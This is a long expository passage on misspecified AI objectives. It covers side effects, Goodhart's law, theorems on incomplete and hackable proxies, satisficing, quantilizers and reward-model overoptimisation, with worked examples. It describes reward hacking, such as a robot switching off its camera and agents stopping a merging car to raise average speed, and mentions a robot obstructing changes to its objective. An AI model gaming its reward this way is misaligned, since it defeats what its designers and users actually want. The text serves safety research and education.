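But a story can make sense and still be physically impossible, or require a plan that the machine would have no reason to choose. Nor can it show how likely the failure is. The ocean case has four premises, and the probability that all of them hold is

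$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4,$$

where each $p$ is the probability of one premise given that the earlier ones hold. If each is 0.9, the disaster has a probability of about 66 per cent. If each is 0.3, it has a probability of about 0.8 per cent. The story reads the same either way.

Vivid detail can make a story more convincing while making it less probable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people rated a California earthquake that caused a deadly flood as more probable than a deadly flood anywhere in North America, although the second includes the first.

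The opposite mistake is to dismiss wrong objectives in general because one story about them is far-fetched. Scialabba reports Wright's view that the paperclip story has attracted the most attention but is not the likeliest route to catastrophe. Walsh agrees, and in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* he ranks paperclips as the second least probable of five scenarios. That ranking doesn't settle how often less exotic objectives will go wrong. Russell gives a much more ordinary example in ERR's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview from November 2026. He suggests that AI agents told to make a profit might steal inside information and trade on it. That objective omits the law, and people are likely to set it.

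Walsh objects that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with power. He argues that turning the planet into factories would require planning permission, and that campaigners would go to court or stand in front of the bulldozers. He compares the factories to data centres, which people are already resisting. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks intelligence alone would be enough. But Bostrom assumes a machine that has already developed very advanced technology and can block interference, so he and Walsh disagree about whether a machine could get that far. The objection is also weaker against plans that don't involve building anything, such as insider trading or a persuasive campaign for smaller families.

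Critics also complain that authors rig these stories by picking the objective, deciding which plan works best, giving the machine the means to carry it out and making sure that nobody stops it. Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, calls Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical or philosophical analysis. Idle Words' sceptical talk *Superintelligence* (2016) similarly calls the computer that takes over the world a stock device of science fiction.

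One reply is that anyone looking for a counterexample is entitled to choose it. Another is that the author is trying to guess what a powerful optimiser would find if it searched through a huge number of plans, including ones its designers never thought of. Researchers have since recorded real systems that exploited the wording of their tasks without any author arranging the outcome.

The second reply works only if the author searches as the machine would. An author looks for the plan that makes the best story, usually the most harmful one, while the machine searches for the plan with the highest score. The two plans can coincide, as in Wiener's war game, where sacrificing the country may win points. They differ in *The Monkey's Paw*, because killing the son is a needlessly elaborate way to get £200. The ocean case has the same weakness. A fair test of any such story is therefore whether the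 harm raises the score, or at least does not lower it.

People can sometimes calculate whether an imagined disaster would happen. Idle Words describes how physicists preparing to test the atomic bomb wondered whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of which plans a capable machine will find, so estimates of the likelihood of these failures have to rely heavily on how real systems behave.

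## What happens to things the objective does not mention

Amodei and colleagues introduce side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Like the robot Alice sent to the purple door, it will probably break the vase if its reward doesn't mention the vase. A penalty for breaking vases wouldn't stop it from shorting out sockets or damaging walls, much as protecting the fish didn't protect the seaweed.

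*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change a plan makes to the world that the goal does not explicitly ask for. The formal version describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. Suppose the list for a room is "the box is on the left", "the box is on the right" and "the vase is whole", and the goal is for the box to be on the right. If a robot breaks the vase while moving the box, the broken vase is a side effect. Even the box no longer being on the left counts as one, because the goal mentions only where the box should be. The earlier *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* (Klassen and McIlraith, 2021) distinguishes necessary side effects, which occur in every plan that reaches the goal, from discretionary ones. The box has to leave the left side in any plan, but breaking the vase is discretionary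 if the robot has room to go round it.

The definition covers both good and bad changes, and people may disagree about which changes are good. If a robot still has the household's only screwdriver after finishing a job, that may be useful for the robot's work but inconvenient for anyone else who needs it. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because the present state of the world may already reflect what people want. This reason is stronger for a living room, where somebody stood the vase upright, than for a hillside after a landslide, which nobody arranged.

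Side effects differ from reward hacking, in which a system finds an easy way to score well without doing what the designer meant. A cleaning robot that breaks a vase on its way to a spill causes a side effect, but it still cleans up the spill. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess hacks its reward if it switches off its camera, because it scores well while the floor stays dirty.

### Predicting changes and valuing them

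In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described an earlier problem about unmentioned things, the frame problem, which is how to state the effects of an action in logic without also stating everything the action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of painting a red object blue and then moving it from the house to the garden. If the program has one rule for how painting affects colour and another for how moving affects position, it cannot conclude that the object in the garden is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving changes an object's colour. A programmer could add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 rules. Researchers instead looked for ways to let a program assume that a property stays the same unless there is evidence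 that it changed, and they have more or less solved the technical problem.

A related problem, the ramification problem, is how to work out an action's indirect effects. For example, a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard has to infer that the spoon in the cup has moved too. Another, the qualification problem, is how to know what could stop an action from working. McCarthy's example was a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe.

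All three problems concern predicting a change, whereas the specification problem concerns how the objective values it. The robot would break the vase even if its predictions were perfect, just as a machine whose objective gave oxygen no weight would still use the ocean catalyst. Poor prediction can also cause side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) examines agents whose models of the world leave out part of their surroundings.

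Klassen and McIlraith nevertheless see a similarity between the frame problem and avoiding side effects, because researchers in both areas fill in what nobody stated by minimising change. In the frame problem, the robot assumes that the vase stays whole unless something breaks it, while to avoid side effects it prefers plans that leave the vase whole.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a problem for the assumption, and it affects the preference too. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge therefore changes a fact about every particle in the universe. If a robot counted changed facts, including whether each particle is a fridgeon, it would rate switching off the fridge as far worse than flooding the kitchen. Nobody would include fridgeons in the count, but someone still has to decide which facts to include.

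### When an optimiser pushes things to extremes

Russell (2014) writes in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

Maximising an objective often, but not always, harms things the objective does not mention. Suppose an apple grower tells a machine to maximise the harvest and lets it pump water from a river where otters live. Every litre it pumps leaves one litre less for the otters. As long as more water produces more apples, the machine will keep pumping until the river is dry.

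The colour of the barn doesn't affect the apples, so the machine has no reason to repaint it. The objective doesn't mention the bees either, but the machine will protect them as long as it needs them to pollinate the blossom. It may stop if the grower buys a cheaper way to pollinate the trees.

Even the otters may be safe, because too much water rots the roots of apple trees. The harvest may peak while the river is still half full, and the machine would stop pumping at that point. Russell's remark therefore holds when a variable missing from the objective competes with one the objective mentions, and when increasing the mentioned variable keeps improving the score. This generalizes the third premise of the ocean argument.

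### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identified conditions under which "often" becomes "always". One referee, whose report appears in NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a set of reviews from a machine-learning conference, welcomed the work as a formal version of Russell's remark. The model has five parts:

1. The world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises whenever any one of them rises.
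2. The attributes share limited resources. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute.
3. Each attribute has a floor, a level below which it cannot fall.
4. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and rises with each of those.
5. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually brings the proxy score as close as possible to its maximum.

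Suppose the robot settles in a state where some attribute the objective does not mention is still above its floor. The robot could score higher by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, so it has not finished optimising. Therefore, if the robot settles anywhere, every unmentioned attribute must be at its floor.

That may not be a disaster, because some floors are quite acceptable. The main theorem adds two conditions under which it is a disaster. First, for every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, any change that goes far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Second, the floor of at least one unmentioned attribute must be low enough.

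The proof starts with any level of utility $u$, however low. Because the set of possible states is compact, one state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least $u$. If an unmentioned attribute can fall a little further from there, the robot can trade some of it for a mentioned attribute and get a higher score. Any possible state with a higher score is worth less than $u$, so the robot ends up below $u$.

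The loss is unbounded in the sense that the robot can push utility below any given level if the floor is low enough. With a fixed floor, the loss may be limited. The result also requires compactness. For a case without it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that a robot can pursue forever while the person's utility keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

### A worked example

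Suppose the river supplies ten units of water. The machine sends $a$ units to the apples and leaves $o$ for the otters, so $a + o = 10$. The grower values both, and the true value of the outcome to her is $\ln(a) + \ln(o)$, where ln is the natural logarithm. The more water the apples or the otters already have, therefore, the less she values giving them another unit. She tells the machine to maximise $a$ and doesn't mention the otters.

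| Water for apples ($a$) | Water for otters ($o$) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

If the machine starts at $a = 1$, the true value rises until the apples have half the water, and it doesn't fall below where it started until they have more than nine-tenths. A grower who checked the results at $a = 5$ would be pleased. The worst damage comes at the end. Between $a = 9.9$ and $a = 9.999$, the apples gain 1 per cent more water while the otters lose 99 per cent of theirs.

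The example meets the theorem's conditions if we measure each amount of water by its logarithm, which has no lower limit. Neither logarithm can exceed $\ln(10)$, about 2.30. If their sum must be at least $u$, neither can be lower than $u - 2.30$, so the set of acceptable states is bounded. If a law guaranteed the otters 0.001 units of water, the sum would stop falling at −4.61.

Much of this result depends on the logarithm, which makes some water for the otters indispensable. If the grower's true value were $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{o}$, it would start at 4, rise to 4.47 at $a = 5$ and end at 3.16 with the river dry, leaving her worse off than she started but not ruined. If her true value were $a + o$, it would stay at 10 throughout, and she would lose nothing.

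Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, since the other two are harder to measure, well-being particularly so. Overall utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. A system that starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being has a total of 16. The maximum is 20, with 5 for each attribute. If no attribute can fall below zero, maximising revenue and engagement quality gives about 7.07 for each and zero for the other two, a total of 14.1. The users are worse off than at the start, but here too the loss is limited.

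### Testing the assumptions

Many goods share a limited resource. Farms and rivers compete for water, and housing and woodland compete for land. A hospital that spends more on surgery has less for nursing, and a website can show only so many posts on one screen. Using a resource more efficiently doesn't remove the competition. If drip irrigation grows the same apples with half the water, a machine that counts only apples will use the saved water to grow more of them.

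The theorem is less useful when resources are being wasted. If the orchard's pipes leak, the machine can water the trees better by mending them, and the otters lose nothing. Real organisations waste a great deal, so an incomplete objective may do good for a long time before the machine runs out of improvements that harm nobody.

One of the NeurIPS referees thought that the assumption that more of everything is always better was "doing a lot of work". People do not want unlimited apples, and a sensible objective might not reward producing them. Another referee objected in 2020 that the model assumed a machine able to perform arbitrary tasks, while real systems had narrow ones. This objection is weaker now that companies give AI agents access to their code, email and accounts. NeurIPS concluded overall that the paper's contribution in formalising "accepted lore" outweighed doubts about how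 it applied to real systems.

The theorem also covers only proxies that ignore some attributes completely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Neth that a proxy could instead respond to every attribute but be simpler than the person's real values. In the orchard, two such proxies can give the otters the same weight of one hundredth and lead to different results. If the machine maximises $\ln(a) + 0.01\ln(o)$, it leaves the otters about 0.1 units of water and the true value is about −0.02, which is poor, but the loss is limited. If it maximises $a + 0.01o$, it pumps the river dry, because a unit of water always scores more on the trees.

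Cross and colleagues show that a small error in an agent's values can be enough to cause a catastrophe. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible combinations of settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The agent's values match for the first three, but it gives the crash a value of 1. It would therefore pass a test that tolerated disagreement about one state in four, and then crash the trains. More generally, if people value some states more than others and consider none perfect, any test that tolerates an error about even one state can admit an agent with catastrophic values. This result doesn't show how often training would produce such an agent.

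Optimisation also has to go far enough to do the damage. If the orchard's pump can deliver only six units, the machine stops at $a = 6$ and the true value is 3.18, close to the best possible. A stronger pump makes the same objective harmful. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in a proxy, so the proxy's quality matters more.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most recorded cases of reward hacking have been benign, and attribute catastrophe to competence. They imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The grid runs as before if the agent does nothing, and random actions are unlikely to do much harm, because the agent would need considerable skill even to get a code change accepted. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently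 capable agent will cause a catastrophe with virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, this result doesn't require the objective to leave out an attribute. But Marklund and colleagues assume that the vast majority of outcomes are worth far less than the present, so an agent that optimises an arbitrary objective almost certainly makes things much worse. Readers who doubt that assumption will not find the proof alarming. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and produces something valuable. In the orchard, this means using a pump that delivers five units, but choosing that pump requires knowing how much the otters matter.

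### Objectives that are content with enough

An agent can also stop early if it is given a less demanding goal. The economist Herbert Simon called choosing a good enough option "satisficing". *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the standard definition, in which a satisficer searches until it finds an action whose value is above a set "aspiration level", then stops searching and keeps choosing that action.

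Suppose the grower says that about five units of water is enough. A machine that opens the valve gradually will stop near $a = 5$, which is the best point for her. But a machine that first considers pumping the river dry will choose that plan, because it also meets the target. Satisficing removes the pressure to find the most extreme plan, but doesn't give the machine a reason to avoid it. A robot whose objective accepts any delivery under a minute may still knock over the vase while carrying the box.

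The aspiration level also matters. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) points out that satisficing becomes optimising if this level lies between the values of the best and second-best options. If the available plans give the trees 4, 6 or 9.9 units, only the 9.9-unit plan meets a target of 8, and that plan nearly empties the river.

A machine that maximises its chance of reaching a limited target has the same problem as the machine in Bostrom's million-paperclip example, because it can always make success a little more certain. Suppose the orchard's flow meter has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a unit. To be 99.9 per cent sure that the trees get five units, the machine has to aim for about 6.5, and to reduce the chance of failure to one in a million it has to aim for about 7.4. Stopping there would do little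 harm, but every further drop raises the probability of success slightly, so the machine won't stop.

A target with an upper limit does better. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) examines agents that aim to bring the expected values of several measures within a chosen range, then use performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. If the grower asks for between four and six units for the apples, the otters also get between four and six, although she hasn't mentioned them. But because the range applies only to the expected value, a machine could toss a coin and give the apples 0.001 units for heads and 9.999 for tails. The average of 5 is within the range, but the true value is −4.61 either way. The performance and safety criteria would have to exclude such gambles.

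Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as a quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. It chooses at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. If the machine picks from the top tenth of pumping plans, spread evenly between $a = 9$ and $a = 10$, the true value averages 1.25. That is worse than the 2.20 the grower started with, but far better than a dry river. If it picks from the top half, the average rises to 2.61, which is better than where she started, but in this case picking at random from all the plans would give her exactly the same average.

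### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies

One remedy is to make the robot keep every unmentioned attribute as it is. Any gain in the proxy score is then a real gain, provided the proxy assigns the mentioned attributes the same value as the person does. But the robot would have to identify a large and partly unknown set of attributes to protect. Researchers have tried to approximate the remedy by penalising change in general. In the orchard, the rule would be too strict. If the river must keep its nine units, the apples can never have more than one, and the grower stays at 2.20. A NeurIPS referee added that keeping things constant can be harmful. If a nearby tree is growing and the objective doesn't mention its height, the robot has to keep cutting it back.

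The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as, roughly, how much utility rises for each extra unit of resource spent on it. In the orchard, the sensitivities are $1/a$ for the apples and $1/o$ for the otters. At $a = 1$ the apples' sensitivity is higher, so the grower should tell the machine to favour them. Once $a$ passes 5, she should tell it to favour the otters. Each instruction is incomplete but improves matters for a while.

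This works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't obstruct people when they change its objective. If it might sacrifice any amount of an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain, the safest course is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, but this requires the assumptions of both remedies.

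The same referee objected that working out the sensitivities requires the person's true utility function, and anyone who had that could give it to the robot. But the grower needs to know only which of the two matters more at the moment. If she thinks to look at the river, she may be able to judge that from what she sees.

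## Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

Suppose the delegates in the ocean example judge success by the readings of a hundred monitoring buoys. A machine could pour alkali into the water around each buoy and leave the rest of the sea unchanged. The original request left out oxygen, while this objective includes the acidity the delegates care about but measures it badly. The readings are a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they want.

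An omission gives something no weight, whereas a bad proxy gives weight to the wrong quantity. Delegates who notice an omission can add a term for it, but adding a term for fish would not make the buoys any more representative. A bad proxy can also be harder to notice. Somebody at the conference may ask about oxygen because nobody has a figure for it, but everybody already has a figure for acidity, and they have little reason to question it because it looks excellent.

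People use proxies because what they want is often slow to appear or too expensive to measure. A school wants its pupils to do well as adults, but it has to judge its teachers this year, so it looks at test scores. Chatbot developers want good answers, but they can't pay people to judge every answer during training, so they rely on a reward model's scores. These proxies are reasonable at first, since pupils with high scores usually know more. But the scores become less reliable when someone tries hard to raise them.

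### Measures that become targets

The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people start using it for control. The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

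Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that the psychologist Donald Campbell arguably had the idea first. Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart's remark because it covers damage to the process as well as to the measure. A test may stop showing who has learned the most even though pupils are learning as much as before, but if teachers spend the year on practice papers, pupils may also learn less.

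Steven Kerr's 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* collected examples of organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. Universities hope that professors will teach well but promote them for research. Soldiers in the Second World War could go home when the war was won, whereas American soldiers in Vietnam could go home when their tour of duty ended, regardless of how the war was going.

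Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to serve both. A university that rewards research may still get decent teaching, because many professors care about their students. But this depends on people responding to something besides the reward.

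In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) derived when an employer should not reward performance at all. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on total effort. The employer pays a wage of $\alpha x + \beta$, where $x$ is measured performance, $\alpha$ is the strength of the incentive and $\beta$ is a fixed sum.

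In one of their cases, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and the job is worthless to her if he takes no care. Suppose he is content to work eight hours a day without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them. On a fixed wage, he will spend four hours on careful work and four on keeping to the schedule if she asks him to. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour of speed pay more than an hour of care, so he puts every hour into speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the owner can measure punctuality perfectly.

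Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that paying teachers by test scores may draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The argument assumes that these tasks compete for a teacher's effort. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, the case for rewarding test scores would be stronger. A school could also divide the job, paying one teacher a bonus for basic skills and another a fixed salary for the rest.

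A fixed wage works for the builder because he does decent work without a bonus. An agent that learns a game from scratch does nothing useful without a reward, so its developers can't do without one. A chatbot is more like the builder because it learns to write passable answers by imitating human text before anyone rewards it. Its developers can then choose how strongly to optimize it for reward.

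### Four mechanisms

The builder's bonus fails because it doesn't account for care. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy that starts as a good guide can fail.

In regressional Goodhart, a score contains noise, so choosing high scores also favors cases where the noise happened to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are unlikely to be the best players.

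Suppose a score $U$ is the sum of the true value $V$ and an error $X$. The two are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If an option scores 4, its expected value is only 2. Since $V$ and $X$ have the same distribution, neither is likely to have contributed more than the other, so on average each contributed half. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula, which for means of zero is

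$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

If the error has three times the variance of the value, a score of 4 implies an expected value of 1. A higher score still means a higher expected value, so the result is disappointing but not harmful. Discounting the scores corrects for the error, and it can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. An option that scores 5 with an error variance of 4 has an expected value of 1, so it is a worse choice than one that scores 4 with an error variance of 1.

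Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a score outside the range in which people checked it. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on fairly short answers, of which the longer ones are better. The model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and a chatbot trained on it will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. Discounting the score for noise doesn't help here, because the relationship between the score and the goal has changed. *Embedded Agency* points out that this is harder to foresee, since the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

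In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Pupils with high grades usually know more than pupils with low ones, but a teacher who changes a pupil's grade from a C to an A doesn't increase what the pupil knows.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person who chose the measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts that when the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

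The mechanisms often occur together. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. She raised the scores without raising what her pupils knew, which is causal Goodhart. It was also adversarial Goodhart, because she acted against the wishes of the people who set the test.

### Errors with heavy tails

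When the noise in a proxy is normally distributed, part of every high score reflects a real gain. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this gain can disappear if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns have heavy tails, unlike people's heights.

For example, suppose value and noise are the same as in the example above, but a scoring bug adds 20 points to one answer in a million, regardless of its quality. If the developers keep answers that score at least 4, the bug makes almost no difference. About 2,300 out of a million answers pass, and their average value is about 2.2. But if the developers keep only answers that score at least 10, fewer than one in a trillion would pass without the bug. Almost every answer they keep will be one that got the extra points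 at random, and the average value of those answers is zero.

In this example, a threshold well above 20 would start selecting for quality again. A heavy-tailed error has rare outliers of every size, so no threshold is high enough to exclude them all. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the value and has a heavy enough tail compared with the value's, the average value of the selected answers falls back towards what it would be without selection as the threshold rises.

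Developers often try to limit such problems by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers, $P$, has moved from the original model's, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Heavy tails can defeat this penalty. Suppose the original model gives an answer that earns a reward of a million with probability $10^{-18}$, and training raises that probability to one in 100,000. The average reward rises by 10, even though the answers are no better on average. The KL divergence is only about 0.0003, because the model behaves as before the other 99,999 times.

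The penalty works much better if the error and the value are independent and both have light tails, and the value has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty under these conditions raises the true value without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, the value is normally distributed with variance 1, and the score contains noise of variance 4 only when the value is between −1 and 1. The noise has a light tail and averages zero at every value. Yet the highest scores go to mediocre answers, because only their scores can be raised by noise, and the average value of the selected answers goes to zero.

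Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random and chatbot-written texts. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. The researchers also searched for text with an unusually high score. A model that produced their best find 1 per cent of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13, so the exploit was very poor. But they could not search all possible text, and they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

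In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the tail of the error is decisive. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. The scoring bug is an example of the weak law, since the selected answers are no worse than random ones.

### When one reward can stand in for another

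These results depend on how the errors are distributed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) looked for proxies that would be safe whatever path the optimiser took. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

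In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If she rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, and it either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is unhackable because an outcome with a higher proxy score never has a lower true score. If she rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

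The proxy that includes both the attic and the bedroom was safe before, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 per cent of the time earns less under the proxy (0.4) but more under the true reward (1.4).

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot can freely vary the probabilities of its actions, any unhackable proxy either gives all the possible policies the same score or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. More precisely, the result holds if the set of possible policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every slight variation of it.

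The argument is simplest when an agent can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either its best plan or its worst. If the two rewards are unhackable, some plan is best by both and another is worst by both. Suppose a third plan has the same true reward as a coin with a 60 per cent chance of the best plan, but the same proxy reward as a coin with a 40 per cent chance. A coin with a 50 per cent chance then has a higher proxy reward than the third plan but a lower true reward, so the two rewards are hackable. They are unhackable only if the two percentages match for every plan, in which case both rewards rank all plans the same way.

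Restricting the agent to policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness, doesn't help, because both sets still contain an open set. But Skalse and colleagues concluded that if the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this result. The policies must differ in more than one direction in how often they take each action in each situation. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or score them equally.

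A designer may know that a safe proxy exists without knowing which one it is. Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, and the robot again chooses whether to clean each room. Rewarding it for the number of clean rooms is safe. If she values the kitchen at 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the other two rooms above cleaning the kitchen alone.

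Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would leave the plates dirty and solve climate change, although no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts a result as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

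Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend training a policy on them in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it.

### More capable agents and faulty rewards

Whether an agent finds a harmful policy depends partly on its abilities. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some used a different quantity to capture the same concept, and others measured the right quantity over too small an area. They trained agents of differing capability on each proxy and then measured the true reward. Skalse and colleagues count reward hacking in five of the nine settings.

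In one simulation, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys but used average speed as the proxy. Agents with small neural networks let the joining car merge, but those with larger networks learned to stop it on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down. The average speed rose, but so did the average journey time, because the stopped car never arrived.

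Pan and colleagues call a sudden change like this a phase transition. It makes testing harder, because a developer who tried only the smaller networks would have seen sensible driving and a proxy that seemed to work. But four of the nine settings showed no hacking, and the researchers chose all nine proxies because they were faulty, so we can't infer from the proportion how common hacking is in practice.

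### Over-optimising a reward model

Pan and colleagues wrote their proxies by hand, whereas Gao and colleagues studied learned reward models, using OpenAI's GPT-3 language models. Having people judge every answer would have required a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as the preferred answer. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

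They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, these curves fitted the gold score well:

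$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted separately for each method, and the original chatbot scores zero. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the score peaks when choosing among about 1,400 answers and returns to zero when choosing among about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

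Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held up when they tested it on up to 60,000. This is better evidence than a curve fitted to all the results afterwards, though it covers only one kind of task.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

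Independent, normally distributed error cannot by itself explain a gold score that rises and then falls, because with such error more optimisation would always give a higher gold score, though a lower one than the proxy predicts. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the chatbot moves towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Kwa and colleagues, whose reward models seemed to have light tails, suggest that the errors depend on quality, so the answers that the reward model overrates most may tend to be bad. The two explanations are compatible, because an answer far from the training data can be both overrated and bad.

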